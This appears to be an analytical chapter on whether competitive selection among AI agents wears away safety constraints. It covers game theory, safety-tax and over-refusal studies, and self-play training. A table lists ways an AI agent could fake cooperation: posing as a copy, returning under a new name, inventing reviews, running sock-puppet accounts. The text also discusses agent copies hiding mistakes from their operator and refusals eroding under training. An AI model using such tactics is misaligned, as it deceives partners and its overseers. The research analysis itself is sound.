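Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) prove in *What to Maximize If You Must* that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goals, some amount of that distortion raises the player's actual payoff. Payoff is almost flat near a player's best choice, so a small departure from that choice directly lowers the payoff very little. The resulting change in other players' behaviour can raise it by more.

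For example, suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In equilibrium each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm has a known disposition to make 4.4, the other's best response is to cut back to 3.8, and the first firm's profit rises to 16.72. If the other firm had stayed at 4, the first would have earned only 15.84, so the direct effect of the disposition is a loss of 0.16 and the rival's response adds 0.88.

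In this example, the profitable disposition is aggressive. If a firm were known to limit its output to 3.6 units, its rival would expand to 4.2, and the firm's profit would fall to 15.12. So the theorem undermines the claim that selection always produces pure payoff-maximisers, but it gives no general reason to expect safety constraints instead. Its main version also assumes that players see each other's dispositions perfectly. Heifetz and colleagues relax this assumption only in an example, where dispositions still survive.

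### Five rules for costly cooperation

Biologists have a related puzzle, which is why animals help others at a cost to themselves. Suppose a cooperator gives up c units of fitness so that a partner gains b. In a well-mixed population with no further structure, defectors, who give nothing, always do better. Martin Nowak set out five mechanisms that can change this, each with a simple condition:

| Mechanism | Cooperation can last if | What it needs | How an AI agent could fake it |
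|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | relatedness > c/b | Help goes mainly to agents with the same trait | Pose as a copy |
| Direct reciprocity | chance of another meeting > c/b | The same two agents meet repeatedly | Cheat, then return under a new name |
| Indirect reciprocity | chance of knowing a partner's reputation > c/b | Stable identities and honest records | Invent reviews, or put a different model behind a trusted account |
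| Network reciprocity | b/c > average number of neighbours | A few lasting connections | Run several accounts that pose as separate neighbours |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | Groups that grow, split and disappear as units | Join a cooperative group and contribute nothing |

In the last row, n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups.

In direct reciprocity, cooperators play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Helping lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. If two agents meet again with probability w after each round, they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two cooperators then earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gains b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is stable when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b. If b = 3 and c = 1, w must exceed one-third for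 cooperation to be stable and one-half for it to also be risk-dominant.

Software agents could easily satisfy some of these conditions. An operator can give all its agents the same prompt, let each deal with only a few others and log every meeting. Clients can inspect an agent's prompt, although that doesn't prove that the agent follows it or will keep using it. But in an open market, new identities are easy to create, and an agent may deal with thousands of partners. Network reciprocity would then require a benefit thousands of times greater than what the cooperating agent gives up.

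Group selection would require b/c above 3 for ten firms with up to 20 agents each, and above 21 for five firms with up to 100 each. The underlying model also assumes that offspring stay in their parents' group, which does not hold if firms copy successful prompts from each other.

These rules protect cooperation among the agents, which may not make anyone else safer. Kin selection could favour copies that hide each other's mistakes from their operator. A tit-for-tat agent stops cooperating with partners that defect, so a rule against lying that worked the same way would permit lying to liars. If a constraint protects bystanders who have no influence over which agents are copied, its benefit under these rules is zero.

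People can supply that benefit by rewarding constrained agents. Lo and Zhao derive a condition that resembles the rule for kin selection. If helping humans uses a fraction c of an agent's resources and humans offer a reward worth a fraction B, selection favours full alignment when (2s − 1)B ≥ c, where s is the probability that humans judge an agent correctly. If helping uses 10 percent of an agent's resources and the reward is worth 20 percent, humans have to be right at least 75 percent of the time. If humans only help agents recover from shared failures, the aligned share of behaviour cannot exceed the failure rate divided by c. When failures occur in 2 percent of generations and c is still 10 percent, the limit is 20 percent, even if humans never misjudge an agent. Judging agents takes effort, and people who leave it to others still benefit, so the rewards may not last.

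### Tests with language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several mechanisms on six agents built on language models from 2024 and 2025. The agents were told to maximise their own points in four games in which self-interest undermines cooperation. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows payoffs after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which better-scoring agents became more common.

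| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their recent record | 0.32 | not measured |
| New partners, with their record and their past partners' records | 0.23 | not measured |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between agents | 0.80 | 1.00 |

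When the games had no mechanism to support cooperation, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only agent that still cooperated about half the time in most of them. Selection increased cooperation when the games added repeated play, mediation or contracts.

Reputation supported cooperation much less than the theory allows. In one of the games, an agent that cooperated gave up 1 point and its partner gained 2, and each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, so the conditions for both kinds of reciprocity held. But those conditions only mean that cooperation can last once it is common, and universal defection is stable too. With new partners, the models even cooperated less with those that had cooperated in the previous round than with those that had no record.

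Tewolde and colleagues found that the agents mostly justified their decisions by self-interest. The results are limited evidence about constraints because the mechanisms gave agents a selfish reason to cooperate. An agent with a rule requiring cooperation would have lost little, but an agent without the rule would have cooperated too. A mechanism favours the constraint itself only if it rewards agents for being reliable when they could gain by cheating.

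### Partner choice and punishment

Partner choice can make a constraint benefit the agent that has it, if agents recognise each other's constraints. In the earlier contract game, constrained partners earn 5 each, an unconstrained agent always earns 3, and the tipping point under random pairing is 60 percent. Suppose instead that agents find a partner of their own type with probability a and otherwise meet at random. A constrained agent then earns 5[a + (1 − a)x] on average, where x is the constrained share. If a is 0.3, the tipping point falls to about 43 percent. If a is above 0.6, the constraint spreads even from a very small share.

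Partner choice also helps in the harsher version, where an unconstrained agent earns 6 by cheating a constrained partner. The constraint always disappears under random pairing in this version, but with partner choice it is stable once common if a is above one-third.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models preferences that influence both whom players match with and how they play. Preferences that combine a concern for efficiency with a liking for similar partners are stable in the model. When players have incomplete information about each other, a preference prevails only if it includes a stronger form of in-group favouritism. This could be a problem for AI agents, because strong favouritism might also exclude safe agents built by other developers.

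An agent that punishes others gives up some of its own payoff, so agents that cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better, like the non-checkers in Chassang's model. In principle, players can identify these free riders by looking at whom each agent dealt with and how those partners had behaved. But when Tewolde and colleagues provided that extra history, cooperation fell.

Threats of punishment must also be credible. Schelling notes that recipients of foreign aid may not believe a threat to end all aid, because carrying it out would hurt both sides. They are more likely to believe that each small misuse of funds will bring a small cut. A marketplace that depends on one large supplier of agents has the same problem if its only penalty is a ban.

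### Shared risk

A rule of conduct can also help a lineage survive when all its copies face the same risk. In the earlier example from Brennan and colleagues, 80 percent of generations reward the task and the rest reward proper conduct, a split that follows from a short calculation.

Suppose a share f of copies pursues the task and each successful copy leaves m copies. The lineage is multiplied by mf in a generation that rewards the task and by m(1 − f) in one that rewards conduct. Its long-run growth factor per generation is therefore

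m × f^0.8 × (1 − f)^0.2.

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), so f = 0.8. With m = 2, the results are:

| Copies pursuing the task | A copy's chance of success | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.21 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

The 68 percent is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2. Growth multiplies across generations, so a task-only lineage dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct, when its growth factor is zero. On average that is the fifth generation, and the lineage's chance of lasting 20 generations is about 1 percent. Where the environment never rewards the task, the best value of f is zero, which amounts to a firm constraint.

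The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If a different customer judges each copy independently, the lineage grows fastest when every copy pursues the task. The penalty for misconduct also has to be severe. If copies that break the rule leave 10 percent as many descendants as compliant ones, the lineage grows fastest with 89 percent of copies pursuing the task, rather than 80 percent. If they leave 20 percent as many, it grows fastest when every copy pursues the task, and selection no longer favours any proper conduct. Few real sanctions remove more than four-fifths of an offender's future copies.

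Brennan and colleagues also study an agent that learns from experience. It chooses each action in proportion to how often that action has been rewarded in the same situation, with each count starting at one. Suppose the agent is rewarded 100 times for following a rule, and then a developer trains it further in a test environment that rewards only the task. It takes 100 task-only rounds before the agent breaks the rule half the time, but an evaluator who checks one decision per round will more likely than not see a violation within 12 rounds. If the agent is first rewarded 1,000 times for following the rule, these figures rise to 1,000 and 37 rounds.

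An agent with finite memory loses its training much faster. If each new outcome moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, seven task-only rounds will make it break the rule at least half the time, however long it was trained before. Small neural networks behaved similarly. One network had about 139 rounds of socially rewarded training per situation and kept rehearsing its whole history. It broke rules 12 percent of the time after 21 task-only rounds. Networks trained to make the same predictions, but without rehearsal, broke rules more than 97 percent of the time after fewer than four task-only rounds. This pattern has not been tested in large language models.

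The alternative to learned conduct is a hard prohibition, which later training cannot change. Brennan and colleagues compare the two for a deployment of 100 copies that meets the same situation 139 times. In the first column below, people never reward the task and a single violation ends the deployment. In the second, they reward it 5 percent of the time, and the deployment ends if no copy is pursuing the task when they do.

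| | Survives if the rule is right | Survives if the rule is sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned conduct, no initial leaning | under 0.01% | 92% |
| Learned conduct, strong initial leaning towards the rule | 25% | 0.1% |
| Hard prohibition | 100% | 0.1% |

The case against prohibition in the last column assumes that refusing a rewarded task leaves an agent with no copies. A customer who loses one sale to overcaution would rarely stop using the agent altogether. If refusing agents keep half their copies and violators keep none, always following the rule gives the fastest growth as long as the environment rewards the task no more than half the time. A learner that took this into account would also be harder to corrupt, since after 100 rounds of conduct training it would take more than 100 task-only rounds to make it break the rule.

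## How much success a safety constraint costs

The examples so far have assumed a value for k, usually 0.05. Finding a real value is hard, partly because most studies of the drawbacks of safety constraints measure something other than lost sales or lost copies.

### Three kinds of cost

The honest seller could lose two sales per 100 conversations because of its rule against exaggeration, yet score the same on a maths test. Safety training could lower an agent's maths score by ten points without reducing its sales, if customers never ask it for maths. A company could also spend a million dollars and six months on safety training that changes neither sales nor maths scores.

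In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, distinguishes lost capability (a performance tax) from the developer's money and effort (a development tax) and delay (a time-to-deployment tax). A method can do well on one and badly on another. For example, AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates training AI systems to have human values as slow to get working, but fairly cheap and very good for performance.

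Selection depends on how well an agent does against its rivals. The operator of the two-seller shop copies whichever agent sold more, without looking at its test scores or training bill. A lower test score affects copying only if customers notice the difference. The training bill matters if it leads the developer to raise prices, launch late or spend less on the next model, but a developer that pays it once can copy the finished agent any number of times. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Turning a base model into one that follows instructions took about nine months the first time and about three by the end of 2022.

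Leike suggests measuring lost capability by how much extra computation an aligned model needs to match its performance before alignment. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, it needs 100 percent more. Leike thought even 10 percent more might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch suppliers.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

Most recent measurements concern reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of test questions. Training on short, immediate refusals cut this to 0.8 percent, but average accuracy on three maths and science tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent. Training on refusals that followed a long chain of reasoning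 lowered accuracy less, to 56.3 percent, but left harmful answers at 30.8 percent. Either kind of training took 15 minutes or less on eight chips, so the development tax was small even for the short refusals, which had a large performance tax.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) went further and defined the safety tax as inevitable. Later experiments suggest that much of the tax came from the training method.

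One cause is that the refusals usually come from another model or a person, so training on them pulls a model away from its own way of reasoning. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, reproduced the tax in the smaller s1.1-7B, whose average accuracy fell from 57.8 to 18.5 percent. When the model first reworded the same training examples itself, accuracy fell only to 48.7 percent, though the share of safe responses was slightly lower, at 96.3 percent instead of 99.5. Ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model could already identify what to refuse.

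Even a model's own responses can be poor training targets. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that safe and unsafe responses differ mainly in roughly the first ten tokens, whereas ordinary training spreads its corrections over the whole response. They instead let the model respond freely and used a copy of it, given safety instructions, to correct it token by token. This gave a better balance of safety and reasoning in all five models they tried, especially the smaller ones.

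Another approach limits how much training can change the model. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used the same immediate refusals as Huang and colleagues, but left the original weights unchanged and trained a very small adapter. In models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, safety matched that of full training and reasoning stayed close to its original level, with slight drops on some tests and gains on others. The method did not work when the goal was to preserve instruction following rather than reasoning, and the tests did not include jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

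Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, address the conflict directly. At each training step they compute the change that would most improve safety, s, and the change that would most improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product s·r is negative, they replace s with

s − (s·r / r·r) r.

This removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning, so small steps don't harm reasoning. The table compares the results, but only comparisons within a row are reliable because the studies used different tests.

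| Study | Model | Safety training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Immediate refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Refusals after long reasoning | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Immediate refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | The same, in the model's own words | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Conflict removed | 65.5 | 64.8 |
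| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Conflict removed | 73.4 | 73.8 |

After the training, the 7B model in that table refused 48 percent of the harmless requests in three tests designed to provoke mistaken refusals, up from 5 percent before. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to the training, mistaken refusals fell to 22 percent and average safety fell from 99 to 96 percent. The table's last two rows appear to show safety with almost no loss of usefulness, but maths and coding tests contain few requests that look dangerous, so they cannot detect these mistaken refusals. A customer whose harmless question was refused would notice immediately. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate safety, recommends measuring safety, usefulness and people's preferences together instead of assuming that safety must reduce usefulness.

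### Safety under continued training

Models can also become less safe when nobody rewards them for being unsafe. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) had three small models improve themselves by training on material they generated, with rewards only for task performance. Over 500 steps, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-4B refused fell from 99 to 70 percent. The share fell from 99 to 75 percent for Gemma-2-2B and from 96 to 72 percent for Llama-3.2-1B.

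Adding a reward for safe outputs slowed this decline but also reduced the gain in capability. Liu and colleagues then tried a different method. In each model, they identified the features (recurring patterns of internal activity) that produce refusals, which made up less than 2 percent of all features. Switching off the refusal features in the Llama model cut refusals from 96 to 49 percent, while interfering with randomly chosen features had no consistent effect. When the models improved themselves again with a penalty for changing these features, refusals stayed above 95 percent and capability rose about as much as it had without any constraint.

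The pattern held in a larger model and a much longer run:

| | Refusals without anchoring | Refusals with anchoring | Capability without anchoring | Capability with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.9% | 98.5% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.2% | 95.8% | 45.8% | 45.4% |

If these figures are right, the models gained almost nothing from losing their refusals. Refusal behaved like a correlated trait, changing because the updates that improved reasoning also happened to affect it. The experiment examined learning within individual models, which did not compete with or replace one another.

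It is less clear that anchoring had no drawbacks. Liu and colleagues report keeping refusals of ordinary harmless requests "below 18%", but a rate near that limit would be a serious problem for a commercial product. The paper also gives two strengths for the penalty, 0.1 and 0.8. In its test of different strengths, high values slightly reduced capability and sharply increased mistaken refusals.

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured safety and success among agents with opposed goals. In a simplified New York City, 150 "blue" agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 "red" agents, without revealing their side, tried to talk them into detours past billboards. All the agents started as copies of Qwen3-4B. Over ten rounds, the researchers labelled examples of the agents' behaviour as desirable or undesirable and trained the agents on them. The share of blue agents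 that reached their destination rose from 46.0 percent to a peak of 57.3 percent in round ten. The share that ended up at a billboard was lowest in round eight, at 70.7 percent.

The safest round was not the most successful one. Sinha and colleagues see a persistent trade-off between safety and helpfulness in this difference, but the evidence is weak. With 150 agents, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the top rounds may have come first by chance. Resisting manipulation is also closer to a skill than to a safety constraint, since it doesn't limit what an agent will do to succeed. Still, the experiment shows how the choice of score could affect selection. The paper's combined score adds a point when an agent arrives, and subtracts a point when it visits a billboard and a little for long journeys. Round ten came first even by that score, so an operator who used it to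 decide which agents to copy would pass over the safest ones.

### What users and buyers reward

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how users react to refusals without running an experiment on them. Language models respond partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation to compare what users did after refusals and after answers in two large public collections of chatbot conversations. In 7 of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

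Simple comparisons can exaggerate how many users leave because of a refusal. Users of the Koala-13B model were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, once Kireyev accounted for what they had asked. People who send risky requests tend to leave early even without a refusal. The effect also depends on the users. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced continuation by 7.6 points in general traffic, but by only 2.9 points in a sample with more risky requests.

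Direct comparisons between models come closer to measuring success against rivals. Kireyev cites a study by Stefan Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users see answers from two models and pick the better one. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for other answers. Pasch did not adjust for differences between the prompts, so this gap may be too large for the same reason as the raw Koala figure.

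How an agent declines a request also affects how users react. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial answers the least negative. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that an explanation raised users' average satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Users in that study were still more satisfied with hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact) than with refusals, so a rule against making things up may lower user satisfaction.

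Leike gives two market examples with opposite results. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, and both of those became more widely used than DALL·E 2, although Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways. People testing InstructGPT preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 because it was much better at doing what they asked, so alignment in that sense was an advantage. But the comparison left out content restrictions, so it is evidence that customers pay for reliability and provides little evidence about whether they pay for limits on harm.

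All these studies and examples concern people choosing a product for themselves or building on one. A bank or hospital that is accountable for an agent's mistakes may value a refusal differently.

### When the cost disappears

A constraint can pay for itself by preventing failures that the operator would otherwise have to pay for. Suppose each subscription is worth $50, and per 100 conversations the honest seller brings in $400 and the exaggerator $500. Liability cancels the difference if it averages $1 per conversation, which could mean one $20,000 settlement every 20,000 conversations. At 100 conversations a month, that is one settlement about every 17 years, so the exaggerator would look more profitable in almost every month. If an insurer charged $100 a month to cover the exaggerator, the two sellers would look equally profitable every month.

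The Chatbot Arena figures allow a rough estimate of k. Suppose an operator copies agents in proportion to their wins, and an unconstrained agent wins 36 of every 100 comparisons. If each refusal lowers the chance of winning from 36 to 8 percent, a constrained agent that refuses 2 percent of prompts wins 35.4 comparisons per 100, and one that refuses 20 percent wins 30.4. In the last column below, the operator also deducts one win per 100 comparisons from the unconstrained agent for the harm it causes.

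| Constrained agent refuses | k if only wins count | k if harm counts too |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of prompts | 0.016 | −0.013 |
| 20% of prompts | 0.156 | 0.131 |

If only wins count, the share of agents with the constraint takes about 140 generations to fall from 90 percent to half when they refuse 2 percent of prompts, and about 13 when they refuse 20 percent. If harm also counts, the constraint spreads at the 2 percent refusal rate, but at 20 percent it is lost almost as quickly as before. The value of k for the same safety constraint can therefore vary widely and even be negative. Developers can lower k by training agents to refuse fewer prompts by mistake, while customers, insurers and courts influence whether the harm an agent causes affects its chance of being copied.

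## Self-play and population-based training

Votes on chatbot answers give only a rough value for k. Games are easier to measure because researchers can count wins exactly, and a program can then copy the winners. Much of the research on games uses self-play or population-based training, and the two methods put different pressures on a constraint.

### The two algorithms

Both methods build on reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. The weights encode the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes.

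The basic loop of self-play has three steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the current policy.
2. Train the agent against the frozen copy.
3. Freeze the improved policy in place of the old one, and repeat.

An agent trained this way tends to specialise against its latest opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two remedies. Fictitious self-play trains the agent against a mixture of its past versions, and a prioritised variant picks the harder ones more often.

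Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the second method as a way to tune training settings, such as how far each update moves the weights. Many agents train in parallel with different settings, and each goes through this cycle:

1. Train for a while on a reward.
2. Measure performance.
3. Compare the result with the rest of the population and, if another agent is doing better, copy its weights and settings.
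4. Alter the copied settings at random and resume training.

The score in step 2 can differ from the reward in step 1, although Jaderberg and colleagues say the two should be correlated. For example, sales agents could train on a reward that penalises exaggeration while the program copies whichever agent sold the most.

Step 1 is learning, and steps 3 and 4 are replacement. Replacement acts on weights and training settings, and also on the reward function if the designers let agents inherit it. In basic self-play, a constraint never puts an agent at a relative disadvantage if both sides have it. The disadvantage appears only when the agent meets an opponent without the constraint.

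### Penalties, hard limits and inherited traits

Suppose designers want a game-playing agent not to ram its opponent. A win is worth 1, and they subtract 0.3 from the reward each time the agent rams. Early in training, ramming raises the chance of winning by 0.2, which is less than the penalty, so the agent learns not to do it. Later, against stronger opponents, ramming raises the chance by 0.4, so the agent learns to ram despite the same penalty.

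The designers could instead impose a hard limit with software that replaces any ramming move with a safe one before it reaches the game. Every copy of the agent has to act through this software, so neither training nor copying can remove the limit. But an agent may still find gaps in the limit, and the designers may decide to remove it.

A third possibility is that each agent inherits its own penalty, which mutation raises or lowers by 20 percent. Two downward mutations take the penalty from 0.3 to 0.24 and then to 0.192. If ramming is worth 0.2, the first mutation doesn't change behaviour, so it spreads or disappears by chance. The second makes the agent start ramming and win more, so the program copies it more often.

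| Form of constraint | Effect of training one agent | Effect of copying winners |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty in the reward | Agent learns to break the rule when that pays | Policies that break the rule spread |
| Hard limit outside the agent | Agent adapts to the limit or finds gaps in it | None on the limit itself |
| Penalty that copies inherit | Agent responds to its current penalty | Smaller penalties spread |

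A large enough penalty can work as well as a hard limit. In this example, any fixed penalty above 1 would deter a well-trained agent, because ramming cannot raise the chance of winning by more than 1. To set such a penalty, designers need to know the most an agent could gain from a violation. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) shows that a game with penalties becomes exactly the constrained game as the penalty weight goes to infinity, and that large finite weights leave a bounded error.

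Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise reward while keeping its average number of violations, or another measure of harm, below a set budget. Some methods enforce the budget with a penalty that adjusts automatically. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Turning Safety into Competence* that a budget on the average can still allow rare catastrophic violations, and that an agent that keeps to its budget against training opponents may exceed it against a new one.

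*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) presents a method that exceeded its permitted cost of zero in six battle scenarios, with average costs from 0.14 to 4.23. In one scenario, raising the permitted cost from zero to one barely changed the win rate, which went from 97 to 96 percent.

### The first experiments

The early experiments show how learning and replacement can each affect aggression and cooperation, though they did not study safety constraints. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) examined learning without replacement. In its game Gathering, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam at each other. Two hits removed a rival for a set time, but firing earned no direct reward. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals lasted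 longer.

In a game where agents picked apples and could fire at rivals, agents with larger neural networks fired more. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earned more by catching prey together than alone, and larger networks cooperated more. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by the difficulty of the behavior, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. An agent may therefore refrain from harm only because it lacks the skill, and this restraint can disappear as it becomes more capable, even if its reward stays the same.

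*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) trained 30 agents for about 450,000 games each of Capture the Flag, in teams of two. In a comparison run, an agent trained by self-play with a reward only for winning learned nothing, so each of the 30 agents had its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as capturing a flag or getting tagged by an opponent. The program periodically compared agents on their estimated chance of winning and replaced the losers' policies, reward tables and settings with copies from better agents. Each copied value then had a 5 percent chance of changing by 20 percent.

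A pair of the resulting agents captured 16 more flags per game, on average, than a pair of human players. After twelve hours of practice, two professional game testers won 25 percent of their games against the agents.

The experiment included no safety constraint, but its reward table included an inherited penalty for getting tagged. Because mutations multiplied each value, this penalty could shrink towards zero but never become a reward. Eleven downward mutations would remove more than 90 percent of it. If the table had included a penalty for breaking a safety rule, the program would have selected for or against that penalty based only on its effect on winning.

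In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tested whether cooperation depends on how a program evaluates inherited rewards. They trained populations of 50 agents, which played games in groups of five. In the game Cleanup, apples grew only if some players left the orchard to clean a water supply, which earned them nothing. In Harvest, apples stopped growing back if players stripped an area bare. In most versions, an agent's reward was its own score plus the output of a small "reward network", which could raise or lower the agent's reward when other players did well. The program copied and mutated these networks.

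| Reward network | Choice of fellow players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Total reward of 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| One per agent, judged on the agent's own score | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent, judged on the agent's own score | Similarly cooperative agents | Very high in both |
| Same one for all five players, judged on the group's total | Random | Very high in both |

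When the program evaluated each network by its owner's score and mixed players at random, the networks evolved to be selfish. Cooperation returned when the program instead evaluated a shared network by the group's total score, a software version of group selection. Policies in that version still spread according to individual scores, so only the social part of the reward had to be evaluated at the group level.

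An operator could try the same with a safety constraint, judging the constraint by its effect on the whole system and the agents' other traits by individual performance. But Wang and colleagues assumed that agents knew each other's rewards perfectly, and their group reward included everyone harmed by selfishness. If a constraint protects outsiders, a group score that leaves them out would not favour it.

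### Safety constraints in robot contests

Later researchers added safety terms to competitive training. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained racing drones by "league-play". Each drone raced earlier versions of itself three-quarters of the time and opponents from a fixed pool of 20 policies the rest of the time. The reward included a small penalty for flying too close to a rival. The researchers compared the resulting policies with ones that had trained alone and could not see other drones.

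Across 64,000 simulated four-drone races, the blind policies averaged 4.93 seconds a lap and the league-trained ones 4.96. The blind policies crashed in most of their races but still took the largest share of first places. The league-trained policies finished more races than any others and rarely came last. Geles and colleagues note that a contest that rewards only first place may favour the blind policies, while any scoring that rewards consistent finishing favours the league-trained ones. Whether an operator spread or eliminated the same cautious policy would therefore depend on how the races were scored.

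This comparison does not isolate the effect of caution, because the blind policies also lacked information. A separate test varied only the size of the proximity penalty. Larger penalties made flight safer but slower, so this constraint did create a competitive disadvantage in speed.

Under selection for first places, blind policies would probably lose much of their advantage as they became common. When four copies of a blind policy raced each other, they collided at the first gate 85 percent of the time.

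Wu and colleagues compared a hard limit with penalties and budgets. Two four-legged robots each tried to cross the other's line first, and a robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers first trained a safety filter that corrects dangerous movements, then trained a policy to play with the filter on. They trained other policies with other safety methods instead of the filter, and added the filter to some of these only after training. The table shows percentages from a simulated tournament.

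| Safety method in training | Games won | Games without a violation | Won, filter added later | Without a violation, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 76.5 | 90.0 | – | – |
| Training episode ends at a violation | 56.0 | 84.2 | 51.3 | 87.6 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 | 75.9 | 53.5 | 89.2 |
| Budget, enforced at each update | 37.6 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 84.3 |
| Budget, with an adjusting penalty | 37.2 | 69.1 | 44.6 | 91.5 |

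Adding the filter after training made the other robots safer but hardly changed how often they won. They kept attempting moves that the filter had to correct. The robot that had trained with the filter had learned to play within its limits without having to discover them by failing. How much a hard limit hurts competitiveness can therefore depend on when the developer introduces it.

These results are weaker evidence about constraints that forbid a winning move. A violation lost the game, so safety helped robots win by design, and every rival had also trained with some safety method. The filter was also imperfect, since violations still occurred in 10 percent of games. Wu and colleagues prove that with perfect filters, which block every unsafe action and no safe ones, opponents who also play safely cannot exploit players in equilibrium. The theorem does not cover opponents willing to play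 unsafely, although in the tournament the filtered robot did well against unfiltered ones.

### Zero-sum and mixed-motive games

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. The best average result an agent can guarantee is

v = max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ),

where π is the agent's policy, σ is the opponent's and u is the agent's payoff. A constraint removes some policies from the agent's options, so it can lower v or leave it unchanged but never raise it.

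In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, an unconstrained player can guarantee an average score of 0. If a rule forbids paper, the player's best policy is to play rock two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. It then loses an average of a third of a point per game to a well-prepared opponent. Banning a move that the best policy never uses would not change the average score the player can guarantee.

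This makes zero-sum play the harshest test in one respect. An agent cannot offset a constraint's disadvantages through trust, reputation or choice of partner, because its opponent never gains from helping it. Self-play is also good at finding weaknesses in such games. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues note in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that some self-play algorithms will converge on an unbeatable policy in any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computation. A constraint can still help an agent that is far from optimal, as the filter did for the robots.

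In mixed-motive games, where players' interests partly overlap, a safety constraint may fare better or worse than in zero-sum games. The trust it earns from other players can make up for the advantages it gives up, but there may also be more ways to gain by breaking it. For example, a rule against lying is no disadvantage in chess, because players gain nothing by talking, but it could be a serious handicap in a negotiation.

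The guarantee for self-play also doesn't hold in these games. Bakhtin and colleagues describe an algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions of the board game Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several human players, because it had not learned the norms that potential allies expected.

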